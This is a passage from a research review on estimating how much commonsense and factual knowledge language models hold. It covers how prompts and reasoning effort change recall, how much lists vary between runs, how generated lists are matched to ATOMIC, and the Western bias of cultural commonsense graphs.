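The same model could appear to know much more or much less depending on the instructions:

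- When the prompt suggested longer lists, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, while its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%.
- When the prompt supplied a fixed list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for web pages, GPT-5.4's precision was 83.9% but its recall only 11.7%.
- Raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6%. At low effort it returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects, and at high effort for 15.

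None of these changes altered what the models had learned. GPT-5.4's lists were empty for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers think may be a side effect of safety training. Long lists can also overstate how much knowledge a model holds. The researchers invented 100 subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements about 43 of them.

These figures concern facts about particular people, places and things, so they don't show what share of everyday knowledge a model would list. Researchers can check whether a birth date is in the reference texts, but nobody has a list of everything that might follow from missing a bus. The prompt probably also affects how much everyday knowledge a model lists. A prompt restricted to ATOMIC's relations, for example, can't bring out what a model has learned about where people keep bread.

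*Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. A large model wrote four plausible sentences for each small set of words, such as "bicycle", "ride" and "street". In one version it wrote the sentences one at a time, and in another it wrote all four together so that it could avoid repeating itself. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each collection. Training on the sentences written together raised a score for variety of meaning from 24.6 to 36.3, but lowered the overall quality score from 48.3 to 40.4. An estimate of how many everyday situations the large model could describe would depend on which prompt was used.

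The difference can be far larger when the aim is to list everything a model knows about a subject. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, asked Llama 3.1 405B for statements about three technical fields, including deep learning. Repeatedly asking "What else?" soon produced little new. They obtained about 20 times as many valid statements by having the model divide each field into subfields, divide those again, and list what it knew about each part. This ratio may not hold for everyday life, which has no agreed subfields. Still, asking separately about shopping, cooking and washing up would probably produce more statements than asking for "facts about food".

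### Which knowledge a model is likely to leave out

If models mostly omit what they rarely read about, a researcher could predict where a list has gaps. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this by asking models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields to very narrow ones. They scored how accurate each reference was and fitted this formula:

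quality = σ(α × log₁₀ P + β × log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The team estimated α, β and γ from the results. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and its shape means that quality rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Size and topic frequency accounted for 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models from four families, and for 74% to 94% within single families.

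A reference is hard to remember because its title, authors and year can't be worked out from anything else, but a model can infer that dropped glasses break from many sentences that never say so. The formula may therefore underestimate how well models know rare everyday facts. Applying it to commonsense would also require the right measure of frequency. If the pattern holds, reporting bias means that models are most likely to lack knowledge people seldom write about, even if they encounter it every day.

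Models can also recall part of what is documented and omit the rest. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only some of them to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Models were more likely to give all the answers when more documents supported the less common one.

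A model may leave out a date because other evidence suggests that it is wrong, so these omissions aren't all failures of memory. But answers to everyday questions seldom conflict. For example, someone may drink coffee to wake up, to be sociable or because they like it. The 52.4% therefore doesn't measure how many such reasons a model would list. Still, with everyday questions too, as with COMET, one good answer doesn't show that a model can supply the others.

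### Stopping points and repeated runs

A model's output doesn't show when its list is complete, so the researcher has to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues stopped after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round enlarged the list by less than 1%, if less than 10% of its output was new, or if it added fewer than three statements. Such a rule shows only that one way of asking has stopped producing many new statements. Asking "What else?" also reached that point long before the model had produced all the valid statements it could.

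Sometimes the list keeps growing without adding any knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, asked models about ancient Babylon and then about every relevant name that appeared in the answers. With English prompts, GPT-4.1-mini finished all ten runs, averaging about 11,700 triples. With Italian, German and French prompts, it was still running after 96 hours and had produced many variations such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout had generated 2.5 million triples, most of them false, when the researchers stopped it.

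Even the runs that finished gave different lists, although they all used the same prompt and the setting that minimises randomness. The number of names varied little, but the Jaccard score for two runs averaged only 0.33. For lists of equal length, this means about half of each list appears in the other. Counting close matches in meaning raised the share to 58%. The figures were higher for narrower subjects, at 61% for a television comedy and 69% for the companies in Germany's main stock index. Well-known names recurred more often than obscure ones.

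A single run is therefore a sample of what a model can produce. To get a more stable resource, the researchers kept only the triples that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This filter is sensible for building a resource, but it makes breadth hard to estimate because it discards whatever a model mentions only occasionally. It would be better to pool the runs and estimate how many entries are still unseen, as researchers do with people's property lists.

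### Matching a generated list with other lists

Comparing a generated list with a hand-built resource again raises the problem that the two may word the same statement differently. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest how serious this can be. They pooled the statements from three sizes of Llama 3.1, removed duplicates, and calculated the share of the pool each model had produced. The shares averaged 27.3% for the smallest model, 36.9% for the middle one and 39.0% for the largest.

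These shares add up to 103.2%. Three lists with nothing in common would add up to 100%, so at most about 3% of the pooled statements came from more than one model. The overlap is probably this low because each list was a small sample of what its model could have stated, and because the matching rule missed many paraphrases. The largest model is unlikely to lack nearly everything the smallest one stated about deep learning, since the two belong to the same family. The matching rule merged two statements if their cosine similarity was above 0.92, and used another language model to classify pairs between 0.70 and 0.92.

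A fairer comparison with ATOMIC would use ATOMIC's own events, so that a different choice of events couldn't lower the overlap. The model would list tails for each event over several runs and prompts. Judges would then check how many of the crowdworkers' tails follow from the model's list, and how many of the model's acceptable tails follow from the crowdworkers' list.

Interpreting the result would also require a human baseline. If a model's list covered 40% of the original tails, its coverage would be close to that of people if a new group of crowdworkers, given the same events, covered 45%, but far below it if they covered 80%.

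### Whose commonsense the lists contain

The baseline would depend on who the crowdworkers were. ATOMIC's triple about dialling 911 to call the police is right in the United States but wrong in England, where the number is 999, and the triple has no field for recording where it applies. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, argue that earlier resources treat their commonsense knowledge as universal when it is probably biased towards the West. They point out that most Americans would expect a wedding to last part of a day with around 100 guests, while many Indians would set aside several days and expect several hundred guests or more. They asked people in both countries ATOMIC-style questions about six rituals, such as weddings and funerals, but the 77 responses were too few for a statistical comparison.

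Language models can generate this kind of knowledge in much larger amounts. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, used GPT-4o to build a graph of everyday practices in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan. They asked the model for ATOMIC-style triples on 65 subjects, such as breakfast in Indonesia, covering what people do, what they need to do first and what they do next. The model then filled in the steps between two actions and continued the sequence, for three rounds. A program merged actions with very similar wording. The team did this in English for all five countries, and also in a local language for every country except England. After cleaning, they had 37,363 triples in English and 16,709 in the other languages.

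Two native speakers for each country judged samples, marking whether each triple was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether longer chains of actions made sense. The table shows the average percentage of positive judgements.

| Country and language | Specific to the country | Correct | Coherent chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 40.0 | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| China, English | 80.8 | 86.9 | 70.2 |
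| China, Chinese | 59.1 | 85.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt, English | 56.9 | 89.2 | 96.1 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 13.4 | 82.8 | 89.9 |
| Japan, English | 72.7 | 88.3 | 42.9 |
| Japan, Japanese | 55.9 | 83.4 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia, English | 40.0 | 81.0 | 72.2 |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 42.1 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

GPT-4o was most accurate about England and least accurate about Indonesia. For the other four countries, English prompts gave more accurate triples than prompts in the local language, and for three of them the triples were also more specific. The gap was largest for Egypt, where few of the Arabic triples were specific to the country. Prompting in the local language therefore doesn't guarantee local knowledge. The first column doesn't measure how much knowledge of a country the model holds, however, because a correct triple about breakfast in England may apply equally well in Ireland or Australia.

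Tonga and colleagues tested whether the triples were useful by adding some to the prompts of 12 smaller models answering multiple-choice questions about Arab and Indonesian culture. Although the judges had preferred English triples, those in the local language helped slightly more. The best average gains were only 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

Tonga and colleagues describe ATOMIC and its successors as largely Western-centric. Their graph supports this only indirectly, since they did not check how many of its triples are already in ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The graph does show that a format much like ATOMIC's can hold knowledge specific to China or Japan, so if ATOMIC has little of it, that is because of the events its builders chose and the people they asked.

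Generated lists have a similar bias. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, asked GPT-3.5 how everyday things differ between cultures, taking many of their starting concepts from ConceptNet. Each entry names the group it applies to, as in (tipping, Japan, not a common practice). Grouping entries with similar meanings reduced the total from about 508,000 to 167,000. Of these, 9,097 are about the United States, 4,597 about Japan and 73 about Māori culture. India has 3,670, though its population is four times that of the United States.

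Naming the group that an entry describes also changes what counts as a mismatch. If one entry says a wedding lasts an afternoon and another says it lasts several days, they look like a contradiction, or like two gaps, until the first is labeled American and the second Indian. Researchers can then treat both as correct and check something more useful: whether each resource covers weddings in both countries.
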